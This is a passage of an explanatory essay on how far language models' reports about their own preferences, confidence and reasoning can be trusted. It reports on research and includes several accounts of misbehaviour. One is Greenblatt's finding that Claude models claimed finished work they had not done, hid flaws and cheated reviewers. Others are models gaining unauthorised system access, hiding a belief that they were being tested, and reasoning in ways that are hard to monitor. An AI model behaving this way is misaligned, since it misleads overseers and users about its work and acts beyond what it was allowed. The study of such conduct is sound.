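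It is less clear how the models arrived at the weights they reported. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may, as a side effect, have taught the models to state the right weights. A model might then be recalling a fact about Macbeth rather than observing how it decides. Park and colleagues' experiment with invented events leaves a similar doubt, because its researchers also put the knowledge into the model by training.

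The results for new characters were meant to show that the benefit extends to weights nobody had instilled. They are harder to interpret, because a model with no examples of Jean Valjean choosing cereal will probably use common sense both to choose for him and to report his weights. Another model might guess those weights equally well. Training on reports could also have improved the scores just by teaching the models to use a scale from −100 to 100. Both models date from 2024, and choosing between condos described by five numbers is very different from interpreting a letter.

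### Where the preference is stored

A model's explanation of its judgment comes from a separate computation that it runs after it has produced its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever determined the answer. Researchers can't tell from transcripts whether it does, so they have to look inside the model.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did so with open models from the Qwen3 family, using the same kind of task. They count a report as introspection only if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes.

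Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to follow the intended preferences long before it could report them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with those preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. Nobody could have detected from its choices alone that its reports were inaccurate. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although none of its training involved reporting. Smaller models chose equally well, but the same training never made their reports accurate. The reports of two of them tended to correlate negatively with the weights they were using, which the researchers can't yet explain.

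To find out what had changed in the large model, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another. They found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the version that reported well. They suspected that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough in the network. They tested this on a 14-billion-weight model that had failed to report its preferences after all 40 layers were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them markedly better. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two versions, because the researchers themselves changed where the model could store the preferences.

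They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences from the same data, and both chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no overall resemblance. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, the same layer was most important for both tasks, while in the inaccurate group the most important layers for the two tasks were 11 layers apart.

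The similarity scores overlap too much to tell whether a particular model reports accurately. All the accurate models were also built on the version trained for 3,000 steps, and all the inaccurate ones on the version trained for 1,000, so the difference may partly reflect the longer training. Even so, the results make it less likely that the accurate models had simply learned statements about the characters that had nothing to do with their choices.

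These results don't show that the models observe themselves deciding. The choice and the report might both draw on one stored preference, much as someone who knows she hates noise can say so without watching herself choose a condo. A report produced this way would probably not meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition for introspection. It would tell a user what the model generally looks for in a condo, but not necessarily why it preferred one condo to another in a particular case.

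### Preferences that models already have

In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer studied preferences that nobody had instilled in the models. They had 436 people and several models choose between homes that differed on six attributes, then say how much weight they had given to each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. Three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people.

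The improvement matters because most of the evidence on self-reports comes from older models. But this comparison, unlike the study by Plunkett and colleagues, didn't use random preferences to guard against guessing. Anyone who knows what home buyers usually want can guess that price and size will count heavily, and newer models may simply be better at guessing. They may also choose more consistently than people do, which would make their choices easier to summarise in six numbers.

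Models' more general reports about themselves have been much less accurate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers 25 models and four personality traits. Each model rated its agreement with statements about how it tends to behave, then responded to scenarios derived from those statements. The ratings predicted the models' behavior poorly, and often didn't even show which models would display more of a trait than others. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that also found large differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

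The level of detail may explain the contrast. Questionnaire items are about a trait in the abstract, while the questions in the housing task were about the same six attributes that had just varied between the homes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* makes a similar point about people, whose stated reasons can be accurate summaries when the report and the behaviour are framed at the same level.

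Some researchers use a more concrete test, in which a model edits a text so that its own decision about the text would change. If the decision does change, the model has correctly identified something the decision depends on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did this more successfully. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made their edits smaller and closer to what people would pick out, which made the explanations more persuasive. But those edits were also less likely to change the decision, so the explanations were less accurate.

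### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also adapted the swapping experiment for language models. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better response in each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu told the model it had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine of the models almost always objected, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive", but praised the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told that it had preferred that response.

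The nine models could succeed without any self-knowledge, because they could read their first answers in the conversation. To see how much they relied on this, Wu repeated the experiment with first answers that gave a choice but no reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still almost never accepted it. The general surge "from near-zero to over 50%" described in the study's abstract fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the group as a whole.

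Wu takes the result as evidence that some models detect the swap by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. But the letter of the chosen response was still visible, so a model that went along with the false claim may have been deferring to the user. In Wu's other tests, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time when the user correctly stated its choice but said the other response was much better. Whether a model catches the swap is therefore weak evidence about its access to its own reasons.

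The explanations are more informative than the detection rates. When DeepSeek-V3 accepted the false claim, it argued for the response it had rejected, so its arguments can't have been the reasons for its original choice. The comparison with people also favors the models less than it appears to, because the models could see the whole exchange, while people saw only the swapped response and had no label to check.

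### How a visible answer gains support

In an ordinary conversation, a model can see the answer it is explaining. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its own answer affects a model. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second message offered advice, supposedly from another model, and invited Gemma to answer again. In half of the conditions, this message showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead.

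Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, measured from token probabilities, by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave Gemma no new evidence about the city.

The effect depended on whose answer Gemma was told it was seeing. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden. In an easy task of picking the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma overturned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it was shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured answers shown as their own.

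Kumaran and colleagues used mainly factual questions and didn't ask for reasons, so their results bear only indirectly on explanations. But they suggest that once a model has called the letter sarcastic, it treats its own answer as evidence for that reading. By the time it is asked for reasons, it is more certain than the letter justifies. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models how much weight they gave each factor in a conversation that contained none of their choices.

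### Explaining a choice made by chance

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested models' explanations in a case where no true reason for the choice can exist. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, the text was identical in every run, so the model's internal state was too. The model therefore couldn't have settled on option 7 in one run and option 3 in another.

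When the models were asked afterwards which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Once an answer was in the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of later tests and defended it in their explanations. An explanation might correctly describe why a number was appealing, but not why the model had chosen 7 in one run and 3 in another, because that difference came from the random sampling of tokens.

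In a control condition, the prompt gave the models both a secret choice and a reason for it, for instance that option 8 was even-numbered. The models then repeated that reason in their explanations. This shows that they can report a reason already given in the text, though doing so requires only reading.

The game is artificial, since most judgments about a letter have causes in the letter. But chance also affects close judgments. One of the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested split its verdicts on a Reddit dilemma two to one. The text was identical in every run, so sampling must have caused the difference. A user who sees one run gets a verdict with reasons, but a different run might have produced the opposite verdict with equally good reasons. Lee likewise treats the explanations that models gave after learning the writers' true ages as plausible text rather than an account of how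 they had judged.

Asking for the reasons first doesn't fully solve the problem. The written reasons may then influence the choice, but the model sometimes makes a different choice than it would have without them. In an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for reasons first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices.

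Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's eventual answer could be read from its activations before it had written any reasoning, and that altering those activations could change the answer. When the alterations pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts in its written reasoning to support that answer, and sometimes cited true facts from which the answer didn't follow.

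### Lasting preferences and single decisions

The evidence on the two sides mostly concerns different things, so it conflicts less than it first appears to. Plunkett, Atkinson and Cash and their colleagues asked models about preferences that governed many choices. Such a preference is stored in the model's weights, so later computations can use it even in a new conversation. Wu and Shkolnikov asked about single choices, which may leave no record except a line of text. The same model can therefore be more accurate in one kind of report than in the other.

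Single choices may also leave some internal trace. In Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word "bread", whether Claude accepted the word as intentional depended on its activations from before the word appeared. A model might in principle use such traces to explain why it read a letter as sarcastic. However, the experiment tested the model's claim about whether it had meant to write a word, which is much simpler than explaining how it weighed several considerations.

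The successful experiments also made the task easier by listing the considerations in advance. The models had to say how much quiet and floor area counted, but they didn't have to identify them as the factors that mattered. An ordinary request for reasons requires the model to do both. In the stockings experiment, people could have carefully rated the importance of texture, colour and thickness and still missed the effect of position, because nobody had listed it as a factor.

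Models can make the same kind of omission. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a moral dilemma from a different viewpoint changed about a quarter of the verdicts. A model might accurately report how it weighed the narrator's honesty against the other person's feelings but never mention that the story was in the third person. Readers are unlikely to notice the omission if the explanation is well written, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that models' explanations have sometimes been rated higher than those of paid human writers.

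*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how to expose such omissions by changing one detail and checking whether the explanation acknowledges it. In its example, a model first judges that Jordan stayed late at work out of generosity. After the word "secretly" is added, the model judges that Jordan stayed to take credit, so an accurate explanation should mention the secrecy. If it doesn't, it leaves out the detail that changed the verdict. The model may have constructed its reasons without using that detail, or it may have used the detail without naming it, and *What Would Falsify It?* argues that the transcript alone can't distinguish these two cases.

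## When to rely on a model's report about itself

A user who has to answer the colleague's letter today can treat a model's account of itself as one more piece of evidence, without waiting for researchers to agree on what counts as introspection. How much weight to give that account depends on how often such accounts prove right on that kind of task and how hard it would be to check another way.

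### What asking is good for

Asking a model for a confidence figure adds only one line of output, and users can do it with commercial models whose activations only the developer can read. The figure can also be informative. On the 99 trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used, the confidence figures that models gave with their answers had an AUC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. These estimates are rough because the models made very few errors, and the models in Kale's October study did much worse on trivia. But even a weak signal can help someone decide which answers to look up first.

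Meyer and colleagues also asked DeepSeek to make five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Its average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Looking up only the claims with confidence below 90% would have exposed four of the five false ones. The researchers recommend using confidence to decide which claims to check against an outside source, not as evidence that a claim is true.

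Other questions may predict a model's failures better than "How sure are you?" In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including effort, ability and confidence. The best single rating predicted failure better than confidence did, by 7 to 10 points of AUC on average. That margin is probably slightly inflated, because choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favors ratings that did well by chance. But effort was the best predictor most often, and it gave less optimistic estimates than confidence. It did best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did best on tasks that needed recall.

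The models gave these ratings after answering, so a high effort rating may reflect only that the answer was long and laboured, which any reader could see. The rating is still just as useful for deciding what to check. But asking for more ratings doesn't always help. A plain average of the ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, because some ratings, such as how pleasant the task was, carried almost no information.

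Developers can also train self-reports to be more accurate, as Plunkett and colleagues did with reported weights. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the conference ICML, argue for making this a general aim of training. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, a developer can put both requests to it and compare. One way to train on such comparisons is to add a second term to the ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$:

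$$\max_{\theta}\;\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\phi$ is higher when the model's description matches its behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts. $\phi$ is useful for judgments because it compares the model only with itself and so needs no answer key. For the same reason, a model that misreads every letter and predicts its own misreadings gets a perfect score on $\phi$. Pres and colleagues keep $\mathcal{L}$ in the objective to rule out trivial solutions, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user.

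### How 25 models describe themselves

People also ask models broader questions about themselves, such as whether they are cautious or tend to go along with the user. The case against relying on what a model says is much stronger for these questions than for its confidence in a single answer.

Earlier studies found that models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour poorly, but most used questionnaires written for people, and human traits may not describe how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this possibility by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times. Their answers to the directly worded items sorted into five traits, and each model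 described itself very consistently across runs.

Contreras then gave every model 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and collected ratings of the responses on the same five traits. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all 2,500 except those from their own developers' models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

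| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the average correlation of only 0.09, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55. Guardedness is the clearest example. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits, so the models clearly differed in how cautious they were, but their self-descriptions didn't show which ones were more cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it well above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but even there the models' self-reports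 had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote.

Twenty-five models is a small sample, and 20 prompts can't cover everything a model does. The study also compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict its own response to a particular request. But the self-reports also depended on the question format. Contreras asked about the same tendencies directly and through short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. Someone who needs a cautious model will learn more from watching several models handle a few dozen realistic requests than from asking them how cautious they are.

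### Four kinds of task, four kinds of check

| Kind of task | What the model's report is good for | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | Choosing which facts to look up first | A reference source |
| Calculation or proof | Choosing which steps to inspect, if checking is costly | A calculator, a test program or a proof checker |
| Judgment with a recorded answer | Ranking cases, if a sample shows that it can | A labelled sample of the same kind of case |
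| Judgment with no answer key | A hint about fragile cases, never a success rate | Repeating and rephrasing, or asking people |

A model's stated confidence is somewhat useful for sorting recalled facts by how likely they are to be correct. It is less useful when the model recalls a fact only partly, or when the fact is local and obscure. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for checking a reference book. A date takes seconds to look up, so there is seldom a reason to rely on the model's confidence when an error would matter.

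Readers have even less reason to defer to the model on calculations. A calculator can confirm that the piñata and its sweets cost $99, but not that the model read the question correctly. If the model had taken "four bags at $9" to mean $9 in all, the arithmetic would still be correct. So the reader has to compare the first line of working with the question, and can use a calculator to check the rest. When a solution is long and no program can check it, the model's confidence after solving the problem is usually a better guide than its confidence beforehand.

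Judgments with a recorded answer need a labelled sample, which is a set of cases from the same work whose true answers are known. Without one, a stated 90% could come from a model that is nearly always right or from one that does worse than chance, as Lee found with six models.

When a question has no answer key, a user can still test how easily the model's verdict changes. For a quarrel between colleagues, the user can give the model the facts again in a new conversation, and then once more as the other colleague would tell them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts that vary between runs are more likely to flip in a retelling, though a verdict that never varies can still be wrong. It also helps to ask "what share of people would agree?" instead of "how sure are you?", because a survey could check the answer.

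Many judgments rest on facts that a user can check, even if nobody can check the judgment as a whole. For example, a model might call a letter sarcastic because the praise in it follows a missed deadline. The user can check whether the deadline was missed. If it wasn't, the verdict is unsupported, however confident the model said it was.

### Two hundred letters

Imagine that a company uses a model to sort letters from customers into sincere and sarcastic. It telephones 200 of the customers and asks what they meant. The model gave 90% confidence on every one of these letters and got 130 right, so for this kind of letter, the company should read the model's "90%" as 65%. The 95% margin of error is

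$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.066$$

or about 7 points, which puts the true rate between roughly 58% and 72%.

Whether to have a person review each letter depends on costs. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $L$ the cost of an error, $C$ the cost of a review and $d$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches. A review is worth its cost when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > C$$

Suppose an error costs ten times as much as a review and reviewers catch every error. At 65% accuracy, leaving a letter unreviewed costs as much as 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 reviews on average, so the company should review them all. If it had relied on the model's own estimate of 90%, the expected cost would have equaled that of one review, and checking would have seemed optional. The margin of error doesn't change the decision, since even at 72% accuracy an unreviewed letter costs as much as 2.8 reviews. If reviewers miss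 some errors, reviewing still saves money at 65% accuracy as long as they catch more than 29% of them.

The company could have reached this decision with far fewer telephone calls. If it had called 20 customers and found 13 letters sorted correctly, the model's accuracy could have been anywhere from about 41% to 85%. That whole range is below 90%, the break-even point at which reviewing stops being worthwhile. Larger samples matter when accuracy is close to that point. Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points would take about 970 letters.

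A model with some sensitivity could save the company money. Suppose the model had instead given 95% confidence to 100 of the letters and got 95 of those right, and given 85% confidence to the other 100 and got 35 right. Its average confidence would still be 90%, and it would still get 130 letters right. But leaving a letter in the first group unreviewed would cost, on average, only half as much as reviewing it, so the company could review only the second group. Those 100 reviews and the five errors in the first group would together cost as much as 150 reviews, compared with 200 for reviewing everything.

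All these figures hold only for letters like those in the sample. Afrin and Shihab found that a correction worked out on a different task can make matters worse. A new version of the model also requires a new sample.

### Checking one model with another

Telephoning customers is slow, so developers often use a second model to check instead. The second model can catch many errors, but it isn't independent in the way a reference book is.

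The first row of Contreras's table gives one reason for doubt. On responsiveness, which covers how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. A developer who compared self-reports only with model judges' ratings would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The correlation with model judges' ratings remained after adjustment for the length and formatting of the responses. This may be because models learn similar ideas of what a helpful assistant looks like and apply them both when describing themselves and when judging others.

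This result is less secure than the general gap between self-report and behaviour. It appeared on only one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04. If the traits were unrelated, chance would produce a difference of that size on at least one of them about a fifth of the time. Contreras calls the result suggestive. The judges, all three of them models, agreed fairly well with people overall, so model judges have some use. But when several judges share a bias, their agreement with one another won't reveal it. The three judges' combined ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

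Meyer and colleagues' check of the biographical claims is a plainer example. They had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each claim with the person's Wikipedia article, and it marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 themselves and found that the model was wrong about 15, even though it had the article to check against.

To fix this, the company could test the checker too, by running its second model on the same 200 letters and counting how many of the 70 errors and how many of the 130 correct answers it flags. The first count gives $d$ for that checker, and the second is the number of false alarms people would have to sort through.

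### Work that looks better than it is

In all these examples, the model gave a single answer. Models now also carry out projects that take hours, and users often read the model's own write-up first. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued that models are improving faster at making work look good than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check.

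Greenblatt used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult projects. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished, or didn't mention a problem they had clearly come across. They almost never volunteered that they were unsure how well they had done. In one case, Greenblatt asked for a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, but the questions the model wrote gave away the result of an intermediate step. When asked to show some examples, the model presented them neatly without mentioning this flaw, but it pointed the flaw out at once when asked whether there were any issues.

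How the question is asked therefore matters a great deal. Greenblatt found that models were mostly honest when probed. If they hadn't completed the instructions, they typically admitted it immediately when asked "did you complete the full instructions?" Requiring a declaration worked less well. In one set-up, a model could stop only after writing that it had gone through a whole checklist, and it sometimes wrote this when it hadn't. It seems safer to ask a model what went wrong than to require it to confirm that nothing did.

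Separate reviewer models helped, particularly when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for. But the write-ups misled some reviewers, occasionally even those told to look for the exact trick the first model had used. A model could also get better reviews by cheating than by working honestly, because it claimed more when it cheated. With a lot of tailoring, prompts and reviewers solved about 80% of one problem and about half of another.

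The essay is based on experience using the models, so it gives no error rates that anyone could check, and Greenblatt describes some of its explanations as guesses. Greenblatt also notes that these projects were unusually hard and ran with little supervision, which probably made the problems more common and easier to see. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming may see these problems much less. Some of Greenblatt's contacts found overselling less severe in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

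Anthropic's own documents were more favourable. Greenblatt quotes its statement that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was its best aligned so far on "essentially every dimension we can measure". Both accounts could be accurate if the problems are concentrated in work that is hard to measure. One reader replied that agents in AI Village had similarly marked tasks in a hacking challenge as completed without doing them. Another expected plenty of cheating in automated safety research, but real progress too. A sceptic could object that a model which makes honest mistakes will write the same confident report as one that is covering up, and Greenblatt concedes that it is often hard to tell which is happening. The distinction makes little difference to someone reading the model's report, because the work is worse than described in both cases.

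Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable projects, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Greenblatt was more pessimistic about work that experts disagree on and that is nearly as hard to check as to do. Judgments with no answer key are an extreme case of such work.

### What developers rely on

Developers have more ways to check a model than users do, and their documents suggest that they don't rely on its word alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned behaviour on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The support it lists includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and an assessment of the models' alignment. Claude's own review of the risk assessment takes up about two pages, after Anthropic's overall verdict.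 That is a reasonable place for a self-report, because the model may notice a gap in the argument that people can then verify, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the model's approval.

After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic named two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and the other was "motivated reasoning". The second affects how far to believe a model's account of its conduct, because a model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion will offer that same reasoning when someone asks it to explain itself, and the explanation may well sound sincere.

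A developer can check a model's claim to be honest against what the model does, though Contreras's results give little reason to expect a close match. But if a model reports that it is content or suffering, nobody knows what observation would show whether the report is right. Contreras suggests that the later stages of training shape how models describe themselves without making those descriptions match their behaviour. If so, a calm report about welfare may reflect training as easily as a distressed one, and neither should count for much on its own. This is a reason to be uncertain about the welfare of AI systems, not to conclude that they have none.

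### Reading activations instead of asking

A developer with access to a model's activations can examine them instead of asking the model about itself. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into this. Researchers have usually caught problems by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

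The most direct method turns activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. They train the two copies together and reward them when the rebuilt activations resemble the originals, which should happen only if the description carries information about the model's internal state.

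In Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these plain-language descriptions of the model's activations revealed cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't say so in the transcripts. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Such descriptions could therefore help when a model's written explanation omits the detail that decided its verdict. Anthropic also presents them as a way to detect dishonest reasoning.

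However, the training does not directly reward a description for being true or even readable. The description only has to help the second copy rebuild the activations, and it could do that even if some of its details were wrong. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using systems built on tools of this kind, but judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

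Other methods of reading activations have produced convincing but meaningless explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many areas without allowing for chance. The paper warns that popular interpretability methods, including probes, can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It calls for testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For example, if a tool describes why a model found a letter sarcastic, researchers could check whether it gives an equally persuasive description when the activations come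 from a different letter.

Even a tool that passed every such test would provide information only about the model. It might show that the words "as always" led the model to judge that the colleague was being sarcastic, but the user would still have to ask her whether she was.
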